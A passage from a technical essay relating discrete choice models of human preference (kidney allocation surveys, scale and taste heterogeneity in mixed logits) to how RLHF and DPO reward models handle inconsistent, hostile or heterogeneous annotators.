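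That total depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The best and worst patients in the table have a combined score of 1.003, while the second and third have 0.339. Freedman and colleagues also tried equally spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order. The totals then become 1.993 and 1.997, so the preference between the two pairs reverses. Changing the scores made very little difference in the simulations, however, which is fortunate because the spread of the scores also depends on how consistent the respondents were.

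The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62 per cent of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the effect occurred among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

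Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange, which would need to consider more than two ages and involve patients, donors and doctors. But American policymakers have already used a related method, the analytic hierarchy process, to turn values into weights for organ allocation. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) discusses this case and warns that a poorly designed method can distort a community's values. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) extends the survey approach to heart allocation.

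### The same question on another day

Freedman and colleagues showed each person each pair once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people, who judged 60 pairs per session. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the order of the patients and attributes varied.

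When nearly everything favoured one patient, respondents gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. For the three pairs that divided respondents, the rate was 86 to 88 per cent. At 86 per cent, two answers by the same person to the same question can conflict up to a quarter of the time. Only five of the 52 respondents gave the same answer every time to each repeated pair.

An unrecorded attribute of the patients can't explain these reversals, because the patients were the same each time. The results therefore fit Thurstone's view, that choice itself is partly random, better than McFadden's, unless a passing mood counts as an unrecorded taste. Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals either. For one pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice, and 9.1 seconds over the others. People's choices were least stable when a weighted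 sum fitted to their own choices rated the two patients as nearly equal, as a logit predicts.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average reversal rates ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair. Models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some people also relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. The choices alone don't show whether these people had worked out what mattered to them, in which case an algorithm should follow their later answers, or were tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones.

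It is harder to tell whether people change their whole way of deciding. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 83 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 78 per cent for models of two different people. But models fitted to a simulated person who applied one fixed rule without error agreed on only 89 per cent, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from fitting each model to so few answers. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change their decision model between sessions. However, random errors by a person with fixed weights would also lower agreement below 89 per cent.

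### Thresholds and single reasons

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States while they chose between patients (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Half used thresholds or changed an attribute in some other way before weighing it. Some considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Others gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

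Eight of the 20 people interviewed settled a difficult comparison by a single attribute. Given the same two patients, one chose by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list. Four people awarded points to each patient, which is close to a weighted sum. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview.

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that enough of one attribute makes up for a shortage of another. Under a non-compensatory rule, some shortages are decisive whatever else the option offers. Suppose patient A has one dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B has three dependants and would gain 8 years. A weighted sum with one point per year and two per dependant gives A 12 points and B 14, so B receives the kidney. Someone using a non-compensatory rule might first check whether each patient has any dependants, and compare years of life only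 if the answer is the same for both. Both patients have dependants, so A receives the kidney for gaining more years. A patient without dependants would lose to A under this rule even if they would gain 40 years.

### Fitting a weighted sum to people who use thresholds

Some non-compensatory rules produce the same survey choices as a weighted sum. In the smaller study by Boerstler and colleagues, the simulated person compared dependants first, then drinking, then crimes and finally life gained, moving on only when two patients tied. Each attribute had three levels. Weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level reproduce all of this person's choices, because the largest advantage on the last three attributes is 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26, less than one level of the first. The two rules predict different choices only outside the surveyed range, where a large enough gain in years of life would outweigh a dependant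 under the weighted sum but not under the ordered rule.

Thresholds are harder to reproduce, because a single weight gives every additional unit the same value. Suppose that having any dependants adds 2 to a patient's utility and that further dependants add nothing. A survey compares patients with zero, one or two dependants, with all combinations equally common and the other attributes equal. Fitting a logit with one weight for dependants gives a weight of 0.90. The model predicts that a patient with one dependant is chosen over a patient with none 71 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 88 per cent. It also predicts 71 per cent for two dependants against one, where the actual figure is 50 per cent. If respondents have the same values but the survey goes up to four dependants, the estimated weight falls to 0.33.

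Such a weight therefore depends on both the respondents and the range of levels in the survey. Choice modellers can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each level, if the survey has enough answers per level. They also have to include levels on both sides of the threshold, or respondents will appear to ignore the attribute.

Freedman and colleagues used two levels per attribute, so a threshold could not have distorted their scores. It would distort them in a real exchange that had to score a 50-year-old. Interpolating linearly between the weights for ages 30 and 70 gives a healthy 50-year-old who drinks lightly a score of 0.30, about the same as a 30-year-old with cancer in remission. If respondents only meant to put the elderly last, the 50-year-old's score should be close to 1.

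The weight on one attribute may also depend on another. Two interviewees counted dependants only if the patient or the children were young. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, connect this to the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that one cannot always judge an act by adding up separately weighted factors. In their simulations, a linear model predicted choices less accurately when the simulated people used more of these interactions. Choosing the most informative question each time usually speeds up learning, but it had little advantage over asking random questions when the simulated people's rules were far from linear.

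*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can represent thresholds. The model learns how much each level of an attribute contributes, with the constraint that the contribution only rises or only falls across levels. One attribute can change the contributions of the others, and the model adds up the resulting contributions. Ordinary logistic regression correctly predicted 90 and 89 per cent of new choices by participants in the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, and the new model predicted 90 per cent in both. For five simulated people who followed rules taken from the interviews, logistic regression predicted 85 per cent of choices and the new model 89 per cent.

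The near-tie on real choices is weak evidence that people use weighted sums. Both kinds of rule predict the same choice for most random pairs of patients, and no model can reliably predict answers that people reverse. For one participant, the new model was right 78 per cent of the time and logistic regression 76 per cent, but the two models differed on how this person decided. In the new model, the first dependant mattered much more than the second, and years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependants, while logistic regression showed neither pattern.

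### Predicting a rule and endorsing it

For forecasting choices, these results support the weighted sum, which is simpler and about as accurate. But accurate forecasts are not enough for allocating kidneys. In one of the repeated pairs, only 52.9 per cent of answers favoured the first patient, but a tie-breaker that follows the majority would give that patient the kidney every time. Two rules with similar average accuracy can also select different patients in some cases, and in those cases the choice of rule decides who receives a transplant.

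One could defend the weighted sum as fairer than a threshold, because it counts each additional month on the waiting list equally, whereas a threshold at six years gives no credit to someone who has waited five years and eleven months. This is a good argument when people use a threshold only to save effort, which a computer doesn't need to do. But the interviewee who treated the loss to one child and to two as equally grave gave a moral reason, which a weighted sum would ignore.

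Cousins and colleagues likewise distinguish the process people actually follow from the one they would want to follow. In the interviews, participants easily mixed up the two. Many chose "assigning weights" as the best description of their approach but could not give precise weights, and some, when asked how they had decided, described the policy they would recommend. One was drawn to a patient's capacity for work "even though I said that shouldn't matter". An accurate model of this participant's choices might give capacity for work a positive weight that the participant had rejected.

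Freedman and colleagues asked for endorsement only at the first step, when 100 people named the attributes that a policy ought to consider. The 289 people who then chose between patients did not vote on the resulting scores. They also weren't asked whether past drinking should count for more than cancer, or whether an exchange should match one type of patient nearly twice as often as another. Researchers could ask such questions directly by showing people cases where a weighted sum disagrees with their own stated rule, and asking which rule an exchange should apply to everyone. Those answers may also change from one day to the next, so researchers would need to ask more than once.

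## Annotators of uneven consistency: what scale can and cannot reveal

Some of the people who judged kidney patients over several sessions almost always repeated their earlier answers, while others often reversed them. Annotators of chatbot answers also vary in consistency, because they differ in expertise, care or fatigue. Economists call this scale heterogeneity, meaning that everyone has the same relative weights but the random part of utility is larger for some people than others. A standard reward model has a single scale, so it treats votes from careless and careful annotators as equally informative.

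### Comparing weights across groups

Suppose a developer fits one reward model to experts' comparisons and another to crowdworkers'. The experts' weights are 0.8 for accuracy and −0.5 for length, and the crowdworkers' are 0.4 and −0.25. Both groups would accept 1.6 extra units of length for one more unit of accuracy, so the simplest explanation is that they have the same tastes and the crowdworkers' choices are twice as noisy.

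Pooling the two groups distorts the ratio only slightly if they judge similar pairs. But suppose the experts see only pairs that differ in accuracy, and the crowdworkers only pairs that differ in length. The pooled weights are then 0.8 for accuracy and −0.25 for length. A system trained on them would accept 3.2 units of length for one unit of accuracy, twice as much as any annotator would. Estimating a separate scale for each group corrects this, but only if the groups also judge some pairs of the same kind.

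Ignoring uneven consistency also wastes data. For evenly matched answers, the information in a comparison grows with the square of the annotator's scale, so one expert vote here is worth about four crowdworker votes. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when reliability varies, a model with a separate scale for each annotator estimates item scores more precisely than one that assumes equal scales. Their proof requires all annotators to be judging the same underlying quantity, such as how strenuous a delivery route is, which has a true answer even if it is hard to measure.

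### Swait and Louviere's test

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two datasets differ only in scale. It compares three fits by log-likelihood, the log of the probability that a fitted model assigns to all the observed choices.

1. Fit each dataset separately. With K attributes, this takes 2K weights.
2. Fit both datasets with the same K weights, but multiply all the weights in one dataset by a relative scale μ, and estimate μ too. Compare twice the loss in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the loss is too large, the ratios between the weights differ, and the test ends here.
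3. Otherwise, fit both datasets again with μ fixed at 1. Twice the further loss, compared with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, shows whether the scales differ.

Suppose each group judges 1,000 pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy and 1,000 that differ by one unit of length, and chooses in exactly the proportions its weights imply. If the crowdworkers' weights are 0.4 and −0.25, the second fit loses nothing, because these are half the experts' weights. The third fit gives a statistic of about 26, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84, so the scales differ. If the crowdworkers' weights were 0.4 and −0.5 instead, the second fit would give a statistic of about 7, and the test would reject the hypothesis that the groups differ only in scale.

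With few comparisons, the test may miss a real difference in tastes. It also can't show why one group has a lower scale, since an unrecorded attribute that matters more to crowdworkers would shrink all their weights, just as inconsistent choices would. And the test requires knowing which group made each choice.

### Ten datasets and two interpretations

Researchers often don't know in advance who is consistent. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, therefore let scale vary randomly across people, as a mixed logit does with the weights. In their model, person n's weight on attribute k is

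σₙaₖ + γdₙₖ + (1 − γ)σₙdₙₖ

where aₖ is the average weight, dₙₖ is the person's deviation from it, and σₙ is the person's scale. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the deviation is unaffected by scale. At γ = 0, scale simply multiplies the person's whole set of weights.

Fiebig and colleagues compared a model with varying scale to a mixed logit with normally distributed weights on ten datasets. The varying-scale model did better on all ten, according to two criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. They took this as evidence that much of what looks like variation in tastes is variation in scale. Their model can describe both people who decide almost entirely by one attribute and people who choose nearly at random.

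Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that the better fit has another explanation. Each person's choices depend only on scale times weight. Suppose that scale α and the weights β for travel time and cost all follow lognormal distributions, with scale independent of the weights. Taking logs of the products gives

log θ(time) = log α + log β(time)
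log θ(cost) = log α + log β(cost)

The products θ are then lognormal too. The choices can identify the variances of the two log products and their covariance. These are three numbers, but the model has four unknowns: the variance of log scale, the variances of the two log weights, and the covariance between those log weights.

If the logs of the time and cost coefficients each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, there are at least two possible explanations. One possibility is that scale varies between people, with a log variance of 0.5, and tastes for time and cost are unrelated. Another is that everyone has the same scale, but people who care more about time also tend to care more about cost. Both explanations predict the same choices, so surveying more people can't distinguish them.

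Hess and Rose illustrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who picked between routes that differed in time and cost. They fitted each type of model with and without a random scale. Values closer to zero in the table mean a better fit.

| Weights across people | Log-likelihood, fixed scale | Log-likelihood, random scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
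| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

Random scale greatly improves the fit in the first four rows. In the last row, adding random scale doesn't let the model produce any new distributions, and the gain in fit is almost zero (2.8). Hess and Rose attribute this gain to simulation error.

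The estimates of scale variation changed just as much. With uncorrelated lognormal weights, the standard deviation of log scale was 1.86 and highly significant. When the weights could be correlated, it fell to 0.12 and was no longer significant, although the two models fit almost equally well.

Wrongly assuming that people differ only in scale can even distort the ratio between weights. In the model from the first row, adding a random scale reduced the estimated value of an hour's travel from 37.91 to 8.65 Danish kroner.

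Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to the usual version of the model by Fiebig and colleagues, in which people's deviations are uncorrelated across attributes. A mixed logit with ten attributes can have 45 correlations between weights, but this version represents them all with a single scale parameter. Households that respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans. The scale parameter absorbs this shared taste for financial incentives along with any real difference in consistency.

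Hess, Rose and Train are right about the algebra. Hess and Rose note that Fiebig and colleagues themselves conceded that one could view their model as just a more flexible distribution of weights. That flexibility can still be useful. Hess and Train cite a 2013 comparison by Keane and Wasi, also on ten datasets, in which a full set of correlations was often unnecessary, though the best model varied by dataset.

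Forecasts are the same whether one calls the parameter scale or correlation, but a developer is justified in giving less weight to annotators with a low estimated scale only if those annotators are actually less consistent.

### Respondents who skipped the instructions

Ignoring attributes can also look like inconsistency. In *Did You Miss Something?*, Sandorf (2018) surveyed 500 Norwegians about protecting cold-water corals. Each made 12 choices among three plans, which differed in the size of the protected area, its importance to industry, its importance as fish habitat, and cost. The survey included a video about corals and another explaining the choices and their attributes. Page times showed that 26 per cent had not finished the first video, 23 per cent had not finished the second, and 18 per cent had finished neither.

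Sandorf first assigned each respondent a probability of belonging to each of two classes, which shared one distribution of tastes but differed in scale. One class had only 7 per cent of the other's scale, so its members chose almost at random. The probability of belonging to this class was 11 per cent for people who had watched both videos and 41 per cent for people who had finished neither. This looks like clear evidence that inattentive people answer more randomly.

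A second model kept scale constant and let people ignore attributes. It improved the log-likelihood over a mixed logit by 186, while the model with two scales improved it by 41. The table shows the estimated probability that a person used each attribute.

| Attribute | Watched both videos | Finished neither video |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the area | 58% | 32% |
| Importance to industry | 35% | 15% |
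| Importance as fish habitat | 66% | 12% |
| Cost | 67% | 74% |

People who had finished neither video mostly ignored the attributes that the second video explained, but considered the cost at least as often as others did. When the model also allowed for two scales, the log-likelihood improved by only 1.7 with four more parameters, and the estimated difference in scale was no longer significant.

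Part of this result is just relabelling, because a person who ignores all four attributes chooses at random, as does a person with a scale of zero. The estimates imply that about 13 per cent of those who finished neither video ignored all four, and 3 per cent of those who watched both. But 13 per cent is much less than the 41 per cent who seemed to choose at random, so most of those respondents probably did use one or two attributes.

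In RLHF, annotators who skip the guidelines may likewise judge answers by tone alone. Their choices are then informative about tone but not about accuracy, and a model that gives these annotators a low scale discounts what they reveal about tone.

### Scale that depends on who the annotator is

Hess and Rose exempt one approach from their objection, which is to tie scale to something the researcher can observe about the person or the task. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this for RLHF, building on the model by Fiebig and colleagues. They call scale the annotator's rationality and make it a function of characteristics x, such as age and education:

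P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x)(r(A) − r(B))))

σ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

The reward r is a weighted sum of features, with the same weights θ for every annotator. The ψ's are known functions of the characteristics. The developer estimates θ and γ by maximising the average log probability of the observed choices.

Because θ and γ multiply each other, the objective may have more than one peak. But finding θ with γ fixed is an ordinary logistic regression, and finding γ with θ fixed is equally well behaved. The algorithm therefore alternates between small steps in θ and in γ. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the true values and the choices depend only weakly on the interaction between annotators' characteristics and the answers' features.

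The term ψ₀, whose coefficient is fixed at 1, makes the problem solvable. Without it, doubling every γ and halving every θ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing the coefficient is a choice of units, like setting the scale to 1 in an ordinary logit, although it still affects training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. The assumption that everyone shares θ separates consistency from taste.

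Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators from 75 countries, using 2,048 features from a small language model. Estimated rationality rose with age, with coefficients of 0.188 for ages 35 to 44 and 0.283 for ages 55 to 64. It was 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, but only 0.009 higher for people fluent in English.

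The confidence intervals, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the oldest of these age groups, are probably too narrow. The method treats all comparisons as independent, but each annotator supplied many of them and some pairs share an answer.

The paper also uses the uncertainty of its reward estimates to choose among candidate answers. Picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, instead of the highest estimated reward, gave better results in 17 of 20 comparisons, according to a separate reward model. This supports using confidence bounds but does not test the annotator model, because both methods start from the same estimated rewards.

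Characteristics such as age may capture only a small part of the variation between annotators. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate line for each PRISM annotator that converts the reward model's output into the annotator's own scores from 0 to 100:

score = slope × reward + offset + error

With few scores per annotator, these lines are unreliable, so Raj moves each one towards the average. An annotator's own slope gets the weight T/(T + V), where T is the variance of true slopes across annotators and V is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. If T is 1 and V is 3, the result is a quarter of the annotator's own slope plus three quarters of the average. Raj adjusts the offsets in the same way.

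For 1,394 annotators, this reduced the typical error in predicting new scores by 8.58 per cent, from 25.52 to 23.33 points. Raj then checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could explain the differences in slope and offset. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variance. The slope also reflects how widely someone spreads their scores, so it isn't quite the scale that Liu and colleagues estimate. But these results suggest that knowing an annotator's demographic group does little to help predict how that person judges.

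Most of Raj's improvement comes from the offsets, since much of it remains when a random shuffle removes all information from the reward. Offsets cancel in pairwise comparisons, and calibration left pairwise accuracy unchanged at 68.3 per cent.

Calibration can still affect training. In one test, a system trained on the uncorrected reward collapsed after moving far enough from its starting model, while one trained on the calibrated reward did not. The size of the reward relative to the penalty may explain the difference.

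### Noise that depends on the prompt

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a separate reward model. It infers an answer's reward from how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. Some prompts are harder to judge than others, so Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise level q for each prompt. The probability of a choice then depends on the reward difference divided by q. They point out that binary choices reveal only this quotient.

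The method therefore also uses data on how strongly annotators say they prefer the better answer. Each level of strength has a fixed margin, which the method subtracts from the reward difference before dividing by q. Under certain conditions, known margins make it possible to separate q from the rewards.

Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Subtracting them has the same effect as lowering A's reward by 2 and B's by 1, so different rewards could account for the margins and q remains unknown. If the margin for A over C is 3, no such adjustment works. Adding the scores for the first two pairs and subtracting the third then cancels out the rewards and leaves

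(−1 − 1 + 3)/q = 1/q

which gives q.

This result has limited practical use, because most prompts in the training data come with only one pair of answers, and the model itself produces the scores. Khorasani and colleagues instead train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, using reward differences from auxiliary systems that were not trained on that prompt. They prove that variation in answer length can show up as noise in this estimate. If two prompts are otherwise alike, the one whose answers vary more in length gets a higher q. Dividing each answer's reward by its number of tokens removes this effect.

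The learned q still improved results. On 800 prompts, a separate reward model preferred answers from the system with the learned q to those of ordinary DPO 65.3 per cent of the time. When q was the same for every prompt, the figure was 56.6 per cent. When the two versions were compared directly, the one with the learned q won 57.7 per cent of the time.

Like the random scale in the Danish data, q makes the model more flexible, and the improvement shows that this flexibility is useful. Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that q measures how noisy the annotators are.

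### Annotators with a negative scale

A scale below zero describes someone who consistently picks the answer with the lower reward. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from annotators who may be hostile, which fits one reward function for simulated robots and a scale for each annotator. The method accepts the choices of annotators with a positive scale, largely ignores the choices of those near zero, and reverses the choices of those with a negative scale.

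Allowing negative scales creates a new ambiguity, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every annotator's scale leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A robot trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all annotators, so that the majority determines the reward's initial direction.

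In 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one hostile one, the method always found the correct reward, but it never did with one reliable annotator and three hostile ones. When it started from a large random reward instead, it found the correct reward in only 36 per cent of the runs with a reliable majority.

In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with one hostile annotator in four, the method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. An ordinary method that trusts everyone equally almost never succeeded. A hostile annotator can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one hostile one, the score after 500 comparisons was 533, compared with 263 when a third random annotator replaced the hostile one.

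All of these annotators were simulated, and the hostile ones reversed the true reward on every attribute. Real people who disagree with the majority usually disagree about only some things. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing dissenters' votes could override legitimate minority views.

### When different tastes look like noise

Suppose most annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of −0.5, while a small minority gives accuracy the same weight but length a weight of 0.5. Both groups are equally consistent. The differences in accuracy and length between answers are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

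A model that assumes shared weights and estimates a scale for each annotator would give the minority a scale of about 0.39, compared with 1 for the majority. The minority would seem less than half as consistent as the majority, although the two groups differ only in taste.

If the standard deviation of length were 3 instead, the minority's estimated scale would be about −0.43. The model would treat them as hostile and reverse their votes, so whenever they chose an answer for its accuracy, it would count the choice as evidence against accuracy.

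Hess and Rose's objection therefore applies only partly to these reward models. Their proof concerns scale that varies randomly and can be inferred only from the choices. Liu and colleagues give the same scale to everyone with the same characteristics, and Hosseini and colleagues estimate a fixed scale for each known annotator. If everyone shares the same weights, the choices determine these relative scales. But Hess and Rose warn that even a scale tied to observed characteristics may pick up unmodelled differences in taste. The higher rationality of older PRISM annotators may mean that they judge more carefully, or that their tastes are closer to the shared reward.

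Swait and Louviere's test could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether the weights of older and younger annotators are proportional. Running it on 2,048 unnamed features would require far more comparisons than PRISM contains, but a developer could run it on a few named attributes, such as length, formatting and the number of factual errors. A difference in scale would be a plausible explanation if older annotators weighted all of these more heavily by the same factor, but not if they weighted errors more and formatting less.

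Repeated questions can help distinguish a missing attribute from a careless teacher, and they are useful here too. The minority in the example would repeat their own choices as often as the majority repeat theirs, so a developer would see that carelessness does not explain the minority's low estimated scale or justify discounting their votes.

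## Annotators with different weights: what a pooled reward model learns

Estimating a separate scale for each annotator can't capture differences in their relative weights. Economists call these differences taste heterogeneity and usually model them by letting the weights vary from person to person. Most developers of reward models instead fit one logit to everyone's pooled choices. The weights they get need not be the average of the annotators' weights.

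### Why repeated choices help

To find the probability of a single choice in a mixed logit, the analyst averages the logit formula over the estimated distribution of the weights w. If the same person made several choices, the analyst multiplies their probabilities before averaging:

probability of a person's choices = average over w of [P(choice 1 given w) × P(choice 2 given w) × …]

Multiplying the probabilities of an annotator's choices before averaging over possible weights assumes that the annotator keeps the same weights from one choice to the next. Suppose half of the annotators give length a weight of 1 and the other half give it −1. The longer answer then wins 50 per cent of comparisons, however much longer it is, just as it would if nobody cared about length. One choice per annotator therefore can't distinguish these two cases. But if each annotator judges two pairs whose answers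 differ in length by one unit, 61 per cent of them pick the longer answer both times or the shorter one both times, compared with 50 per cent if nobody cared.

Reward models usually can't use such patterns, because developers pool the comparisons without recording who made them.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that pooling can get even the direction of a preference wrong. In its example, people choose between an option and a fallback whose utility is zero. Suppose 70 per cent of people mildly like the option, with a utility of 1, and 30 per cent strongly dislike it, with a utility of −3. The average utility is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the option makes people worse off on average.

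The people who like the option choose it 73.1 per cent of the time, and the others choose it 4.7 per cent of the time. Overall it wins 52.6 per cent of comparisons, so the pooled logit gives it a reward of 0.10. If the dislike were −100 instead of −3, the average utility would be about −29, but the option would still win 51.2 per cent of comparisons. The people who dislike it already choose it so rarely that a stronger dislike can barely lower its overall share of wins.

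Training magnifies the error. Suppose the starting model produces the option and the fallback equally often, and the developer uses a Kullback-Leibler penalty with τ = 0.1. A system trained on the pooled reward produces the option 74 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for one trained on average utility.

### How pooling discounts decisive people

With many attributes, the same effect distorts the weights. Let x be the difference in attributes between two answers, w·x the resulting utility difference for a person with weights w, and s the logistic curve. The pooled weights ŵ that maximise the average log probability satisfy

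average of x × s(ŵ·x) = average of x × s(w·x)

where the right-hand side averages over people as well as pairs. If the attribute differences are normally distributed around zero with covariance matrix Σ, a standard result called Stein's lemma turns the average of x × s(w·x) over pairs into Σw times the average slope of the logistic curve. Σ then cancels from both sides. The slope of the curve at any point is s(1 − s), so

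ŵ is proportional to the average over people of v(w) × w, where v(w) is the average over pairs of s(w·x)(1 − s(w·x))

A choice made with probability s has variance s(1 − s). Pooling weights each person by this variance, so people who choose decisively count for less.

Pooling limits the influence of people with extremely strong preferences but doesn't remove it, so Aouad and colleagues overstate their own result when they write that such people are ignored in the limit. As w grows, v(w) shrinks in roughly inverse proportion, so v(w) × w levels off. If the attribute differences are independent with a standard deviation of 1, someone whose only weight is 0.5 contributes 0.118 to the average, someone whose only weight is 2 contributes 0.303, and nobody can contribute more than 0.399.

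Suppose there are only two annotators. One has weights of 2 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and the other has weights of 0 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity. The contributions above give a pooled ratio of 0.303 to 0.118, or about 2.6 to 1 in favour of accuracy.

The pooled logit's ratio of 2.6 is wrong in either case, but whether it is too low or too high depends on why the first annotator's weight is larger. If this annotator cares four times as much, the average weights are 1 and 0.25, and the right ratio is 4 to 1. If both care equally but the first is four times as consistent, the right ratio is 1 to 1. Choices identify only the product of scale and weight, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

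### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues treat the size of an annotator's weights as strength of preference and try to recover the average weights across annotators. Their sign estimator picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices, regardless of how confident each prediction is.

The average weights predict the majority's choice for every pair of answers if people's tastes are symmetric around the average, so that every deviation is as common as its opposite. Suppose the average utility difference between two answers is d, and a particular person's difference is d + e. If d is zero, someone with deviation e chooses the first answer with probability s(e), and someone with deviation −e chooses it with probability s(−e). These probabilities add up to one, so the answers tie. Any increase in d raises everyone's probability of choosing the first answer, so the majority always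 favours the answer with the higher average utility.

The two annotators above satisfy this condition because they lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the average. With enough comparisons, the sign estimator would recover the ratio of 4 to 1. But if the annotators differ only in consistency, the correct ratio is 1 to 1, and the sign estimator's 4 to 1 is further from it than the pooled logit's 2.6 to 1.

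The example with the mild majority violates the condition. The option wins 52.6 per cent of comparisons, so the sign estimator favours it too, although its average utility is negative. The sign estimator therefore doesn't solve the problem Aouad and colleagues use to introduce it.

A mixed logit is symmetric when its weights are normally distributed, but not when they are lognormal, with a few very large values. Lognormal weights fitted the Danish route choices better, so symmetry may be a poor assumption for attributes that a few people care about intensely.

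The estimator also has practical costs:

- Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, where a correctly specified logit needs four times as much.
- The number of correct predictions changes in jumps as the weights change, which makes it hard to maximise. In practice, the researchers replace the jump with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.
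- The method recovers the weights only up to a common factor, so the developer still has to choose how strongly to train on them.

### A test on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated Americans, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini received a summary of these answers and estimated how likely the person would be to prefer one chatbot response to the other, for 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a weighted sum of 2,880 features to each simulated person's probabilities. They treated the 200 fitted sets of weights as the truth and generated choices from them.

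The ordinary pooled logit produced weights at an angle of 63.2 degrees to the true average, where 0 means the same direction and 90 means unrelated. The sign estimator reduced the angle to 41.6 degrees. The estimated weights and the true average favoured different answers on 11.6 per cent of pairs with the pooled logit and 8.2 per cent with the sign estimator. If answers varied equally in all directions, an angle of 63.2 degrees would mean disagreement on 35 per cent of pairs. The large errors must therefore lie mostly in directions where these answers rarely differ, though a system trained on the reward could move in those directions.

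The researchers also tried a latent class model, which uses each person's repeated choices. With two groups, it performed better than the pooled logit, but with three or five it performed worse than with two. The sign estimator performed better than all of these models.

Both angles can be measured here only because the people are simulated and their true average is known. The test also shows that the estimator can help when tastes are not exactly symmetric. But the simulated people chose exactly as a logit with a complete list of features predicts, so the test does not show how well the estimator works with annotators who tire or overlook errors. All 200 also came from one language model, so they may be more alike than real people are, or differ from one another in other ways than real people do. The size of each person's weights depends on how confident GPT-4o-mini was about that person's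 choices, and that confidence may have little to do with how much the person cares.

### The pooled reward as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes what pooling does without assuming that reward is a weighted sum of attributes. If the reward model can give each answer any reward and annotators compare every pair equally often, the pooled logit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against all the others.

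At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so answers with more wins must have higher rewards.

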